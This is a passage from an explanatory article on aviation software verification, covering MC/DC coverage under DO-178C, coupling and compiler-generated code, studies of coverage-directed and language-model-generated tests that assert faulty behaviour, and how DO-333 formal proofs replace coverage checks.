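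All of this takes longer than writing a test from the code to close the coverage gap. For the maintenance flag, such a test would set airspeed to 100, turn the flag on and expect the autopilot to stay connected, because that is what the code does. The test would pass and bring MC/DC to 100%, hiding the flag just as a code-derived test would hide the gear-warning branch. If the tester instead took the expected result from the requirement, which makes no exception for maintenance, the test would fail on the same inputs, and someone would have to decide whether the flag or the requirement is wrong.

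An engineer who investigates a coverage gap has to read the code to find out what the tests missed. This does not break the rule as long as the engineer uses the code only to see where to look, and takes the reason for the new test and its expected result from the requirement. Chilenski drew the verification process as a flow chart in which incomplete coverage leads back to the methods for deriving tests from requirements. He deliberately left out a step for writing tests directly from the uncovered code, though he admitted that this would be "the first temptation". He argued that tests from the requirements improve engineers' understanding of how the system should behave, whereas tests from the code only demonstrate how it does behave.

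### Links between components and code added by the compiler

The measures described so far apply to statements and decisions inside a component. A program can also fail because its components interact incorrectly, so DO-178C requires the tests to exercise two kinds of link between them, data coupling and control coupling. *A Non-Intrusive Approach for Measuring Data and Control Coupling b/w Software Components* (2024) defines data coupling as a component's dependence on data it does not exclusively control, and control coupling as how, or how much, one component influences the execution of another.

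Suppose an altimeter component supplies the height in metres to a gear-warning component that expects feet. Each team tests its own component with suitable inputs and reaches full MC/DC. In the aircraft, a height of 1,500 feet arrives as 457, which is below the limit of 500, so the warning sounds far too early. This is a fault in data coupling. If a scheduling component ran the gear warning before the altimeter component had updated the height, the fault would be in control coupling.

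Romanski told Wong that some coverage tools extract each function and test it in isolation, with an artificial environment replacing the other components. He considers this fine for the individual functions but says it leaves "a big verification hole" for the links between components. Rapita Systems' *Discover Data Coupling & Control Coupling* notes that levels A and B require independence for this objective. DO-178C leaves the developer to define what counts as a component, so two companies could draw the boundaries differently and have different links to test.

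The second addition concerns the compiler, which translates source code into the object code that the processor runs. One source statement can become several machine instructions, and some compilers add instructions of their own, such as a check that an array index is within bounds. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by Beizer, author of a standard book on testing, that tests covering every source statement might cover 75% or less of the object code.

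Developers may measure coverage on source code or object code. Rapita Systems quotes DO-178C as requiring additional verification at level A if the compiler or another tool generates code that does not trace directly to source statements. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* follows an approach proposed in another CAST paper, which is to find the untraceable code that a compiler generates and then verify it. This extra work only has to show that the untraceable sequences are correct. Many developers believe that they must repeat the whole MC/DC analysis on the object code, which Hayhurst and colleagues call a misconception.

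Most projects rely on tools to measure coverage. A typical tool inserts probes into the program, small pieces of code that record what has run. The probes change the program, so engineers usually run the same tests with and without them and compare the results. Some tools skip decisions with too many conditions, which an engineer must analyse by hand. Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007), in *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, found 31 commercial coverage tools. They wrote a trial set of checks, ran it on three of the tools and found anomalies in all three. They attributed part of the wider difficulty with coverage tools to disagreement over what the coverage measures mean.

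### Faults that full coverage can miss

Coverage measures the share of existing code that the tests exercise, so it cannot reveal missing code, such as the pitch condition left out of the earlier autopilot program. It can also miss a wrong number, because MC/DC treats a comparison such as `airspeed < 120` as a single condition that is either true or false. The three autopilot tests above use airspeeds of 100 and 200 knots, so they would pass with the same coverage if the programmer had typed 102 instead of 120. Hayhurst and colleagues therefore recommend three tests for each comparison: slightly below the limit, at the limit and slightly above it.

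Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss misplaced brackets. Hayhurst and Veerhusen give the requirement "A and (B or C)", which a programmer codes as "(A and B) or C". The tests TTF, TFF, TFT and FTF satisfy MC/DC for both versions and give the same results for both. The two versions differ only when A is false and C is true, and none of the four tests includes that combination.

The tests that MC/DC requires also depend on how the programmer writes the decision. In another example from Hayhurst and colleagues, an aircraft has two generators, and the software should switch off some electrical equipment if one fails and more if both fail. Three tests cover the failure of the first generator alone, the second alone, and both together. If the programmer writes the condition for a single failure as "fail 1 xor fail 2", these tests satisfy MC/DC, even though none covers the case where both generators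 work. If the programmer writes it as "(fail 1 or fail 2) and not both", which behaves identically, MC/DC also requires a test of that case.

That test could catch an error that the other three miss. If the programmer had wrongly written the partial cut as "not (fail 1 and fail 2)", the three tests would all pass with full MC/DC, but the software would switch off equipment during every normal flight. A competent tester would include normal operation anyway, since the requirements imply it. But if the tester forgot, the coverage report might not reveal the omission, depending on which operators the programmer chose.

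Programmers have a motive to choose the form that needs fewer tests. Hayhurst and Veerhusen cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which 74% of respondents described the cost of MC/DC as substantial or nearly prohibitive. One way to lower it is to calculate parts of a decision in advance and store them in temporary variables:

```
A := B or C
E := A and D
if E then ...
```

Some developers and tool makers counted only the last line as a decision, because the program chooses between two paths only on that line. Under that reading, the tests need only make E true once and false once, so decision coverage and MC/DC become the same. The autopilot's maintenance flag could then disappear from the coverage report if the programmer moved it into an earlier line. CAST's *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)* (2002) rejected this reading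 as a serious weakening of the tests, though the paper is not official policy. CAST recommended the literal definition in DO-178B, which counts every true-or-false expression as a decision wherever it appears, so the first two lines also need MC/DC.

The literal definition reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Written on one line as "(B or C) and D", the decision needs four tests. Split over two lines, it needs only three, because each line counts as a separate decision. With the values in the order B, C, D, the tests TFT, FTF and FFT satisfy MC/DC for both lines. But C is true only in the second test, where D is false, so the final output, E, is false whatever the value of C. An analyst who checks one line at a time would report full coverage, even though the same three tests would still pass if the programmer had left C out. Tracing each effect through to the final output, as Hayhurst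 and colleagues do in their method, would reveal that the tests never show C affecting E.

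## What has been measured when tests are written from the code?

The invented autopilot examples show that tests written from the code can reach full coverage and still miss a fault, but only experiments can show how often this happens. Older experiments study tools that search for inputs that cover more of a program's code. Newer ones study large language models (AI systems trained on text and code) that read a program and write complete tests for it, including the expected results.

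### Inputs chosen to reach coverage

*The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (Gay, Staats and colleagues, 2015) compared generated tests with random ones on seven systems. Four came from the avionics manufacturer Rockwell Collins. Two of these are parts of the software that manages the windows of a cockpit display, and the other two select the vertical and lateral modes of a flight guidance system. A fifth system, written at NASA, models a space shuttle docking with the International Space Station. The last two control the drug delivery and the alarms of an infusion pump.

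For each item the coverage measure requires, such as making a particular decision come out false, the tool used a model checker to search the program for suitable inputs. Sun and colleagues also used a model checker, but with requirements. The technique achieves the highest coverage that the program allows. Gay and colleagues then removed redundant tests and drew a random set of the same total length for comparison, since a larger set tends to find more faults wherever its tests come from.

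They made 250 copies of each system, each with one seeded fault such as a wrong operator or variable, and counted how many of these faults each set of tests detected. The expected results came from the correct program, so the experiment measures the effect of taking test inputs from the code, but not the effect of the more serious mistake of taking expected results from it as well.

The table gives the median share of seeded faults that the tests found when the researchers compared only the system's outputs with the expected ones.

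| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral modes | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Flight guidance, vertical modes | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Cockpit display, first part | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, second part | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, drug delivery | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

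Random tests found more faults in all four avionics systems, and almost twice as many in the first part of the display software. Tests generated for decision coverage did even worse on that part, finding 13.1% of the faults, while random tests found 32.2%.

The generated tests did run the faulty code. When the researchers checked every internal variable, the same MC/DC tests found 88.6% of the faults in the first part of the display software, up from 18.6% when they checked only the outputs. Most of the wrong values never reached an output. MC/DC requires a condition to affect its decision, but the decision need not affect anything a tester can see. Checking every internal variable would solve this, but working out the correct value of each one usually takes too much work.

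In a shorter paper, *Moving the Goalposts* (2014), Gay, Staats and colleagues explain that such tools tend to take the shortest path to each coverage item. They change a few inputs and leave the rest at their default values. The random tests in the 2015 study changed every input and ran for up to ten steps, which gave a wrong value more chances to show up.

Random tests performed poorly on the other three systems because large parts of those programs run only after a specific sequence of inputs. Even 1,000 random tests met less than half of the MC/DC obligations for the docking system. The generated tests reached much more of the code but missed more than half of the seeded faults in each of the three systems.

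The infusion pump software also came with real faults, which its developers had corrected in a later version. The researchers generated tests from the faulty version, as a company unaware of the faults would have to. They counted failing tests because they could not tell which fault had caused a failure. In the drug-delivery software, which had seven faults, 1.8% of the MC/DC tests failed, against 27.3% of the random tests. Masking explains part of the difference, since the MC/DC tests failed more often than the random ones when the researchers also checked internal variables. But several of the faults were omissions, such as the lack of a check to stop an infusion from starting with an empty drug reservoir. A coverage tool measures only code that exists, so it does not require a test for a missing check like this one or the missing pitch condition in the autopilot.

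In the alarm software, about 94% of the tests in each set failed. The researchers attribute most of the random failures to one fault at start-up, so this figure is weak evidence of how many different faults the tests would find.

Gay and colleagues also tried a stricter measure called observable MC/DC, which requires the effect of each condition to reach an output. It would have revealed the split decision described earlier, in which the tests never showed C affecting E. When the researchers compared outputs, tests generated for this measure found more seeded faults than random tests did in all seven systems. In the first part of the display software, they found 90.5% of the seeded faults. But the measure is harder to satisfy and does not solve the problem of omissions. On the real alarm faults, 40.4% of the tests generated for it failed, compared with 94.4% of the random tests.

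### Coverage as a target and as a check

The ordinary coverage measures did better when the researchers used them to select tests rather than to generate tests. They started with random tests and kept only those that added coverage. In the vertical mode logic, the selected tests found 81.9% of the seeded faults, while a random set of equal size found 76.6%. Selection for MC/DC also helped in two of the other avionics systems. In the first part of the display software, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Selection made almost no difference in the three remaining systems, where the initial random tests had covered too little of the code.

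Gay and colleagues conclude that coverage can be useful as a supplement to another way of making tests but is unreliable as a target. A tool that aims for coverage stops once coverage is high enough, so a high figure mainly shows that the tool worked. When tests are made without aiming for coverage, a gap can reveal something that nobody had considered.

DO-178C relies on the same distinction, but the study supports it only indirectly because the comparison tests were random, not derived from requirements. The researchers cite an evaluation by Dupuy and Leveson that is closer to aviation practice. In that evaluation, MC/DC improved functional tests that engineers had written from requirements.

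They also warn that the standard does not require the two steps to be done in that order, so following it depends on the tester's honesty. This warning applied more to DO-178B than it does to DO-178C.

An earlier experiment shows that a tool can generate uninformative tests from a specification as easily as from source code. In *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy Criteria?*, Heimdahl, George and Weber (2004) generated tests from a formal model of a Rockwell Collins flight guidance system and seeded 100 faults in copies of the model. Tests that covered every state in the model found 32 of the faults, tests that covered every decision found 56, and tests that covered every transition between states found 58. Random tests that took the same amount of computing time found 66.

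This happened because the aircraft carries two of these systems, one for each pilot, and the inactive one copies its state from the active one so that it can take over. The easiest way for the model checker to reach almost any state was to make the system inactive and have it copy that state from the other system. The resulting tests covered the states without running the logic that normally chooses between them. After the researchers ruled out this shortcut, the state tests found 46 faults and the transition tests 59, still fewer than the random tests.

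This problem could also affect tools like that of Sun and colleagues. The tool correctly takes expected results from the requirements, but it may still pick inputs that do no more than satisfy the coverage measure. The added boundary values make the inputs less arbitrary.

### Misguided tests from language models

When language models write tests, the main problem is the expected result. A model that reads a function can work out what it returns for a given input and write that value into the test. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% of approaches that use language models to generate expected results included the program under test in the prompt, while 30% included a specification.

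*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) measured how often the resulting tests protect a fault. The study used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a public collection of real bugs in 17 open-source projects that holds both the faulty and the fixed version of each method. Eleven models wrote the tests, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 13 settings. Each model received each method with some surrounding code, once in its faulty version and once in its fixed version. The researchers then ran every test on both versions, which gives four possible outcomes.

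| On the faulty code | On the fixed code | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Correct, but does not touch the fault |
| Fail | Pass | Bug-finding |
| Pass | Fail | Misguided: the test asserts the fault |
| Fail | Fail | Wrong about both versions |

Of the tests the models wrote from the fixed code, 0.46% were misguided and 8.51% found the bug. For tests written from the faulty code, the figures were 3.84% and 2.98%. The fault in the prompt made misguided tests about eight times as common and bug-finding tests about a third as common. The fixed code serves only as a comparison, since a developer who had it would already have found the bug.

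One of the methods, `StringUtils.equals`, checks whether two pieces of text are the same. Java can store text in several types of object, including String and StringBuilder. The method should compare only the text, so "abc" in a String and "abc" in a StringBuilder should count as equal. The faulty version uses String's own comparison, which returns true only if the other object is also a String, so it reports that the two are different.

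A model given the fixed method wrote a test asserting that these two objects are equal. That test fails on the faulty code and exposes the bug. Given the faulty method, the same model wrote a test with the same two objects but asserted that they are different. This test passes until somebody fixes the bug. The model chose the right inputs both times and only the expected result changed, so better inputs would not have helped. This is the natural tendency that FAQ #44 describes in human testers.

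Most tests that pass on faulty code are harmless, because a faulty method usually behaves correctly on most inputs. The faulty `StringUtils.equals`, for example, works correctly on two Strings. On average, each setting produced 2,181 tests that passed on the faulty code, and 93.77% of them also passed on the fixed code. An earlier paper, *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used the share of tests that pass on incorrect code to estimate how far the code had misled the model. Zhao and colleagues object that most of these tests are valid and that the share therefore greatly overstates the problem.

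Even a small percentage can do harm, because few tests exercise the fault. Given faulty code, each setting produced on average 138 tests that asserted the faulty behavior and 104 that exposed the fault. A developer who saw only these tests and did not know which version was right would find more tests supporting the bug than the fix.

### Better models and more misguided tests

Zhao and colleagues found that this problem was worse in the better models they tested. The models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from fixed code also wrote the most misguided tests from faulty code. The correlation was 0.90, on a scale where 1 means that two quantities rise together in a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Part of this may reflect that some models write more tests of every kind. The correlation between the percentages, which allows for that, was 0.72.

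The models that reasoned step by step show the same pattern. When they wrote tests from fixed code, 8.99% of the tests found the bug, compared with 7.96% for the models that answered directly. When they wrote tests from faulty code, 4.61% of the tests were misguided, compared with 2.94%, and they also found fewer bugs. OpenAI's o4-mini was an extreme case, with 9.52% of its tests finding bugs when written from fixed code but only 1.44% when written from faulty code.

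A plausible explanation is that a model that is better at working out what code does will reproduce its behaviour more accurately, whether or not that behaviour is right. For further evidence, the researchers used three openly available models to score tests written by other companies' models. The scoring models assigned misguided tests a higher probability when given the faulty code than when given the fixed code, and assigned bug-finding tests a lower one.

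All these models belong to the 2025 generation, which included Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Much stronger models have come out since, and 13 settings are too few to predict how they would behave. A model that knows enough about a program's purpose might recognise the fault and test for the right behaviour, which would reverse the trend. But the results give no reason to assume that greater skill at reading code will remove the problem on its own. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 publications available by the end of July 2026 and still list correct expected results and fault detection as open problems.

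### Replacing the code with a description

Since the faulty code leads to the wrong expected results, Zhao and colleagues tried leaving it out when asking for tests. They first asked the model to describe what the method was meant to do, without quoting the code, and then asked for tests using this description instead of the method. In another version, the model had to look for logical mistakes and missing checks before writing the description. The table compares these approaches with several alternatives.

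| What the model had when it wrote the tests | Misguided | Bug-finding |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code and a description of it | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to look for mistakes first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Neither the code nor a description | 1.62% | 2.52% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after looking for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |
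| Fixed code | 0.46% | 8.51% |

The description helped only when it replaced the code. Adding it alongside the code changed little, as did telling the model to look for mistakes while the code was still provided. Removing the code without adding a description reduced misguided tests the most, but it left the model with little information about the method. Only 57% of the resulting tests passed on either version of the method, compared with 81% of those written from a description.

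The practical gain is clearer from the number of methods in which the tests found the bug. This rose from an average of 45 with the faulty code to 73 with the simple description and 87 with the more elaborate one. Although the elaborate description nearly doubled the number, the tests still missed the bug in almost three quarters of the 318 methods. Another drawback was that the model sometimes invented a mistake and wrote tests for behaviour that neither version of the code had. The share of tests that failed on both versions rose from about 16% to 18%.

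Two people read 636 of the descriptions, half from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half from Qwen3-Coder-Plus, to see what had happened to the bug.

| What the description said | Gemini: methods | Gemini: bug found | Qwen: methods | Qwen: bug found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct behaviour | 198 | 80 | 151 | 55 |
| The faulty behaviour | 48 | 6 | 66 | 14 |
| Neither | 72 | 14 | 101 | 17 |

Of the 48 Gemini descriptions that preserved the bug, 24 led to at least one misguided test, compared with 13 of the 198 that gave the correct behaviour. Test quality therefore depends largely on whether the model recovers the intended behaviour when it writes the description.

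The model can't take the intended behaviour from the faulty lines, so it has to infer it from the method's name, the surrounding code and general knowledge of programming. In one example, a method inserts text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without replacing characters that a browser would read as commands. The simple description did not require escaping, and the model wrote three misguided tests and none that found the bug. In the elaborate version, the model wrote that such text needs escaping and produced five tests that found the bug.

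Any experienced programmer could have spotted that omission without knowing what the web page was for. Many faults in aircraft software can't be spotted that way. If a programmer types 102 knots instead of 120 in the autopilot code, a description derived from the code will probably give 102 as the limit, because nothing in the name or the surrounding code suggests another number. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may lack the knowledge to infer the right behaviour in specialised or proprietary systems. Defects4J is also public, so a model may have seen the fixed methods during training. The researchers argue that rewriting the code as a description makes simple recall less likely, but a model that has memorised the fix could also include it in the description.

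In DO-178C terms, such a description is a reverse-engineered requirement. It can help a developer find bugs, but tests derived from it would not be requirements-based, because nobody derived the description from the requirements at the level above. It also repeats the fault in 15% to 21% of cases, by the two readers' counts.

A description written independently of the code is closer to a real requirement. Huang and colleagues gave 11 models the task descriptions from three sets of programming exercises, with correct code, incorrect code or no code beside them. They also tested prompts that contained only code. Providing a description improved bug detection by 34%. Zhao and colleagues found that a description beside the code helped little, but their descriptions came from the faulty code itself rather than from the task the programmer had to solve.

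Incorrect code made the tests worse even when the models also had an independent description. On HumanEval, one of the three sets, 80.4% of the tests agreed with the correct solution when the models had the description and correct code, compared with 57.1% when they had the same description and incorrect code. Bug detection fell from 87.4% to 75.0%. On 41 harder examples from real projects, the models detected 13.5% of the bugs when they saw correct code and 7.1% when they saw incorrect code.

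Huang and colleagues also report that models were less easily misled by code they had generated themselves. This is surprising because the argument for independence suggests that an author will repeat a mistake in the test. The finding is a single result on short exercises, with models from 2024 or earlier, and concerns code that the model reads back as text. It does not show that a model that misreads a requirement will notice the error when it tests its own work.

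### Coverage of model-written tests

Most studies of model-written tests judge them by coverage, so it matters whether coverage predicts how many bugs the tests find. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, examined this using the same 318 methods and 13 settings. They used one set of tests for each combination of method, setting and code version, making 8,268 sets and 101,123 tests in all.

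When the models had seen correct code, the settings whose tests reached higher average branch coverage, a close relative of decision coverage, also found more bugs. The correlation was 0.861, across only 13 settings. Among test sets from a single model, it was usually below 0.2. A buyer could therefore use branch coverage to choose between two models, but it would help little in choosing between test sets from the same model.

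When the models had seen faulty code, the correlation was weak however the researchers grouped the data. The tests for `StringUtils.equals` suggest why. The misguided test and the bug-finding test call the method with the same two objects, so they run the same lines and have the same coverage. They differ only in the expected result, which a coverage tool does not check.

Mutation testing, in which researchers make small changes to a program and count how many the tests detect, has a similar limit. On correct code, it predicted bug detection about as well as branch coverage, with a correlation of 0.863. But it starts from tests that pass, so on faulty code it would exclude every test that had found the bug.

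These results differ from those of a well-known 2014 study of human-written tests. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that larger sets of tests have higher coverage and detect more seeded faults, and that much of the apparent link between coverage and fault detection disappears when the sets compared have the same number of tests. In the model-written sets, size made little difference. Zhao and colleagues point out that Inozemtseva and Holmes drew tests at random from a whole project, so a bigger sample automatically covered more of it. In their own study, each set tests one method, and its size depends partly on how much testing that method needs. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Zhao and colleagues found the strong correlation only when they compared one model with another, which Inozemtseva and Holmes did not do.

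The result on faulty code is the relevant one for an engineer deciding whether a finished program is correct, because the program may contain faults. If it does, high coverage from code-derived tests gives little reason for confidence.

### Misguided tests that stay in a project

A misguided test causes most of its harm after a project has accepted it. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) followed such tests, which they call fault-enforcing, through the later history of three Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They seeded faults in or near the code changed by 145 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but some test could detect.

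A language model then received the code before the change and the faulty code after it. It wrote a test for the changed lines and revised it up to six times, until the test passed and covered those lines. Depending on the project, between 8% and 17% of the tests were misguided, and between 2.4% and 4.8% revealed the fault.

Even the lower figures overstate how well existing tools reveal faults. These tools usually accept a test only if it passes on the code being tested, so they discard every test that reveals a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the tests that still failed after the last revision in order to count them. Under the usual rule, none of the accepted tests would have revealed the fault it was supposed to guard against.

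The share of misguided tests is two to four times that in the Java experiment. The comparison is loose because these faults were artificial and came from parts of the code that the existing tests checked poorly. Repeated revision may also have raised the share. When Zhao and colleagues let models revise tests that had failed to run, three rounds with the faulty code added an average of 32 misguided tests and 18 bug-finding ones. With a description instead of the code, three rounds added 18 misguided tests and 36 bug-finding ones.

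Charoosaei and colleagues then applied the later pull requests with each fault still in place. After several of these changes, between 83% and 91% of the misguided tests still passed only on the faulty code. In a second simulation, faults from successive pull requests accumulated in the same codebase, along with the tests that enforced them. At the end of the history, between 83% and 92% of the faults still had a test enforcing them, including about 20 of the 23 in SciPy. The developers' own tests detected only 14% to 30% of the faults.

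The simulation assumes that developers accept generated tests without reading them. A careful reviewer might reject some, but would need to know the correct result and has no reason to look for it when the test passes. Once somebody fixes one of these faults, the test fails on the correct code and, as with stored outputs, the developer must work out whether the change or the test is wrong.

Charoosaei and colleagues also describe a follow-up to work by Konstantinou and colleagues, which found that tests generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests generated from correct code. The proportional loss is similar to the one Huang and colleagues measured on real projects, although the programs and methods differed.

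### Tests written after the bug is known

One comparison with human testers seems to show the opposite. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 20 of 29 real bugs from Python projects, while the projects' existing human-written tests detected 5. On a wider set of 52 tasks that included these bugs, coverage was similar, with the model's tests running 88.5% of the lines and the human-written tests 84.8%.

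But the model had much more information than just the code. A search tool gave it material about each bug, including a description and the changes that fixed it. The developers had written their tests before the bug was found, or without reference to it. The experiment therefore does not show that models write better tests than people given the same information.

It does show a sensible use for models. A developer who has just fixed a bug can give a model the bug report and the fix and ask for a test that will catch the bug if it returns. The test's expected result then comes from a decision about what the program should do, not from the faulty code. Vathana and colleagues say the model's advantage disappears without such information.

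## What takes the place of coverage when software is proved instead of tested?

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests ran, but a proof does not run the program. It shows that a property holds for every input the precondition allows, whichever path the program takes, so it leaves no unexercised code to measure. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, describes the work of the group that drafted the aviation guidance on proof. It calls measures such as MC/DC "not meaningful for analyzing the sufficiency of a formal analysis".

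But coverage analysis also exposes code that no requirement accounts for, and a proof does not do that by itself. Suppose a programmer implements the autopilot requirement correctly and then adds two more lines:

```
disconnect := airspeed < 120 or pitch > 25
if maintenance then
    stall_warning := false
```

Requirements-based tests leave the maintenance flag off, so a coverage report would show the last line as uncovered. If an engineer instead proves that `disconnect` is true exactly when required, the proof succeeds. The specification does not mention the stall warning, so the prover does not check it.

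A proof does better when the unrequested code affects an output that the specification mentions. Decision coverage missed the maintenance flag described earlier, which kept the autopilot connected, and only MC/DC revealed it. A prover would reject that program, because the specification has to hold whether the flag is on or off.

### The four checks in DO-333

DO-333, which RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011, lets developers replace structural coverage with four checks where they use proof. Wiels lists the titles of these checks in *Formal Methods in Aerospace*.

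| Title in DO-333 | What the check should catch | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage of each requirement | A requirement without a proof, or a proof that rests on a false assumption | The prover; people justify the assumptions |
| Completeness of the set of requirements | Inputs or outputs for which nobody specified the behaviour | Tools find gaps between cases; people review the rest |
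| Detection of unintended dataflow relationships | An output that depends on something it should not | A tool, using dependencies that people wrote down |
| Detection of extraneous code including dead code and deactivated code | Code that traces to no requirement | People |

The checks that replace coverage belong to Table A-7, which holds the coverage objectives. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains that proof changes the objectives for judging the verification, but not those for the executable code itself. The method must also be sound, which means it never reports a property as true when the property may be false.

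A proved requirement holds for every input that the proof's assumptions allow, so "complete coverage" means listing those assumptions and justifying each one. A proof about the autopilot might assume that airspeed lies between 0 and 500 knots. If a broken sensor reports −1, the proof does not apply. In SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof, most assumptions are easy to find. According to AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance*, they are typically assertions in the code that the tool could not prove, and engineers check them by testing or review.

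The completeness check looks for gaps in the specification. DO-333 requires that "the required output has been specified" for all input conditions, and that the input conditions have been specified for every output. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe how to check this. An engineer divides the requirements into cases, then checks that the cases do not overlap and that together they include every input. A simple text search can confirm that each case mentions each output, and a manual review completes the work. Moy and Ledinot add that formal methods cannot solve the general problem of finding every missing requirement. For example, if the requirements never mention pitch, a tool cannot detect that it matters.

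The dataflow check would catch the code that changes the stall warning. The design lists airspeed and pitch as the component's inputs and `disconnect` as its output. A tool that traces the code finds that the component also reads the maintenance flag and changes the stall warning. Someone must then add the missing requirement or remove the code. The comparison is automatic, but the list of intended dependencies is only useful if it comes from the design. If an engineer copied the list from the code, it would include the stall warning and the check would find no mismatch.

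That leaves code that has no effect on any output, such as a branch that can never run. DO-333 calls for "review or analysis (other than formal)" here. Moy and Ledinot attribute this to a result from computability theory, by which any tool that finds such code without raising too many false alarms will also miss some of it. That makes the tool unsound, and DO-178C does not allow unsound tools for this purpose. So people read the code, using methods that vary between projects. Testing has the advantage here because a coverage tool marks unreachable code automatically.

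### An autopilot that always disconnects

Suppose an engineer writes a formal specification for the autopilot but includes only part of the requirement:

```
postcondition: if airspeed < 120 then disconnect = true
```

The programmer writes a single line:

```
disconnect := true
```

The prover accepts this program even though it disconnects the autopilot at every speed. The postcondition requires the program to disconnect the autopilot below 120 knots but doesn't restrict what it does at higher speeds.

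| Check | Result for the one-line program |
|---|---|
| Each requirement covered | Passes, because the prover established the only formal requirement for every input |
| Requirements complete | Fails, because the specification gives no output at 120 knots or above |
| No unintended dataflow | Depends on whether the tool also reports inputs that the program should use but does not |
| No extraneous code | Passes, because the line runs and traces to the requirement |

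AdaCore describes SPARK's dataflow contracts as strict in both directions: the tool verifies that the program uses the listed inputs and no others. With airspeed and pitch on the list, it would report the one-line program. But a slightly different program would get past it:

```
disconnect := airspeed < 300 or pitch > 25
```

This version uses both inputs and satisfies the postcondition, but it disconnects the autopilot at every speed below 300 knots. Only the completeness check is sure to catch both programs.

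Ordinary coverage would not have exposed the one-line program if the testers had worked from the same incomplete requirement. A test at 100 knots passes and runs the only statement, and the program has no decisions to cover. The completeness check is stricter than coverage in this case.

Specifications like this one are easy to write by accident. AdaCore's guide contains a short procedure that replaces every occurrence of one value in a list with another. Its postcondition requires every element that held the old value to hold the new one, but does not constrain the other elements, so a procedure that overwrote the whole list with the new value would satisfy it. AdaCore uses the example to show how the prover treats calls between procedures, not as a model of a complete specification.

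The engineer repairs the autopilot specification by writing two cases. If airspeed is below 120 or pitch is above 25, `disconnect` must be true, and for every other input it must be false. The prover then rejects both faulty programs.

The engineer could also close the gap in the wrong way, with one case for speeds below 120 knots and another for 120 and above. These two cases do not overlap, and together they give an output for every input. A tool would report the specification as complete, although pitch is missing. The dataflow check could still reveal the omission if the design lists pitch as an input. Otherwise, someone would have to compare the formal text with the English requirement to find it.

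When a developer translates a requirement into logic, DO-333 requires a review or analysis to show that the result is a "conservative representation" of the original. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) defines this to mean that whatever is true of the formal version must also be true of the thing it represents. The definition works well for simplified models. In Joyce's example, a model of a power switch is not conservative because it leaves out one of the three inputs, which lets an engineer derive that the power stays off when it may in fact come on.

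However, if the definition is applied literally to requirements, the incomplete autopilot specification satisfies it, because everything that follows from "disconnect below 120 knots" also follows from the full requirement. The draft helps with a note that precise notation is an advantage only if it keeps "fidelity to the intent of the informal requirement". Joyce thought it was unclear how a developer could show an authority that a representation is conservative.

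### When proofs and tests share a component

According to Wiels, formal analysis cannot replace the tests that run the software on its hardware. Many developers will also want to prove the parts of a program that suit proof and test the others. Joyce quotes the drafting group's conclusion that "it was only practical to establish coverage for a software component" by either proof or testing, not a combination. If a developer uses any tests to show that the executable code complies with its requirements, conventional structural coverage applies.

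Suppose an engineer proves that the autopilot disconnects at every airspeed below 120 knots, then tests the pitch condition at 200 knots, once with 30 degrees of pitch and once with none. Neither test shows that airspeed affects the decision, so MC/DC is incomplete. The coverage figure doesn't include the proof, so the engineer has to write a test at 100 knots even though the proof already established that the autopilot disconnects at that speed. Joyce worried that developers might end up doing almost as much testing as they would without proof.

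Brown and colleagues describe a second case in which developers must return to ordinary structural coverage analysis. They must do so if they cannot demonstrate that the set of requirements is complete. This makes sense, because a proof against an incomplete specification leaves any behaviour the specification omits unexamined.

AdaCore's approach is to prove some components and test others. When the SPARK prover examines a procedure that calls another, it tries to prove that the call meets the called procedure's precondition. It then assumes that the called procedure's postcondition holds, whether or not anyone has proved that. If the called procedure is too complicated to prove, or is written in another language such as C, engineers can test it with its contracts switched on, so that the program checks each precondition and postcondition as it runs. The proof of the calling procedure then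 depends on those tests, so their thoroughness matters more than if they supported only the procedure being tested.

### Does the compiled program keep the property?

Engineers usually prove properties of source code, but the aircraft runs the object code that a compiler produces from it. Testing largely avoids this problem because the tests run the compiled program. For proof, DO-333 adds an objective called property preservation, under which the developer must show that the properties proved for the source code still hold for the object code.

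One method is to study the compiler's output. Moy and Ledinot recommend coding rules that exclude hard-to-trace features, compiler settings that preserve the order of the program's steps, and the traceability analyses that compiler vendors supply. Level A projects already examine untraceable object code. AdaCore points out that after a proof, the study must also cover traceable object code, since no low-level test has run it. Qualifying the compiler instead is rare because of the effort.

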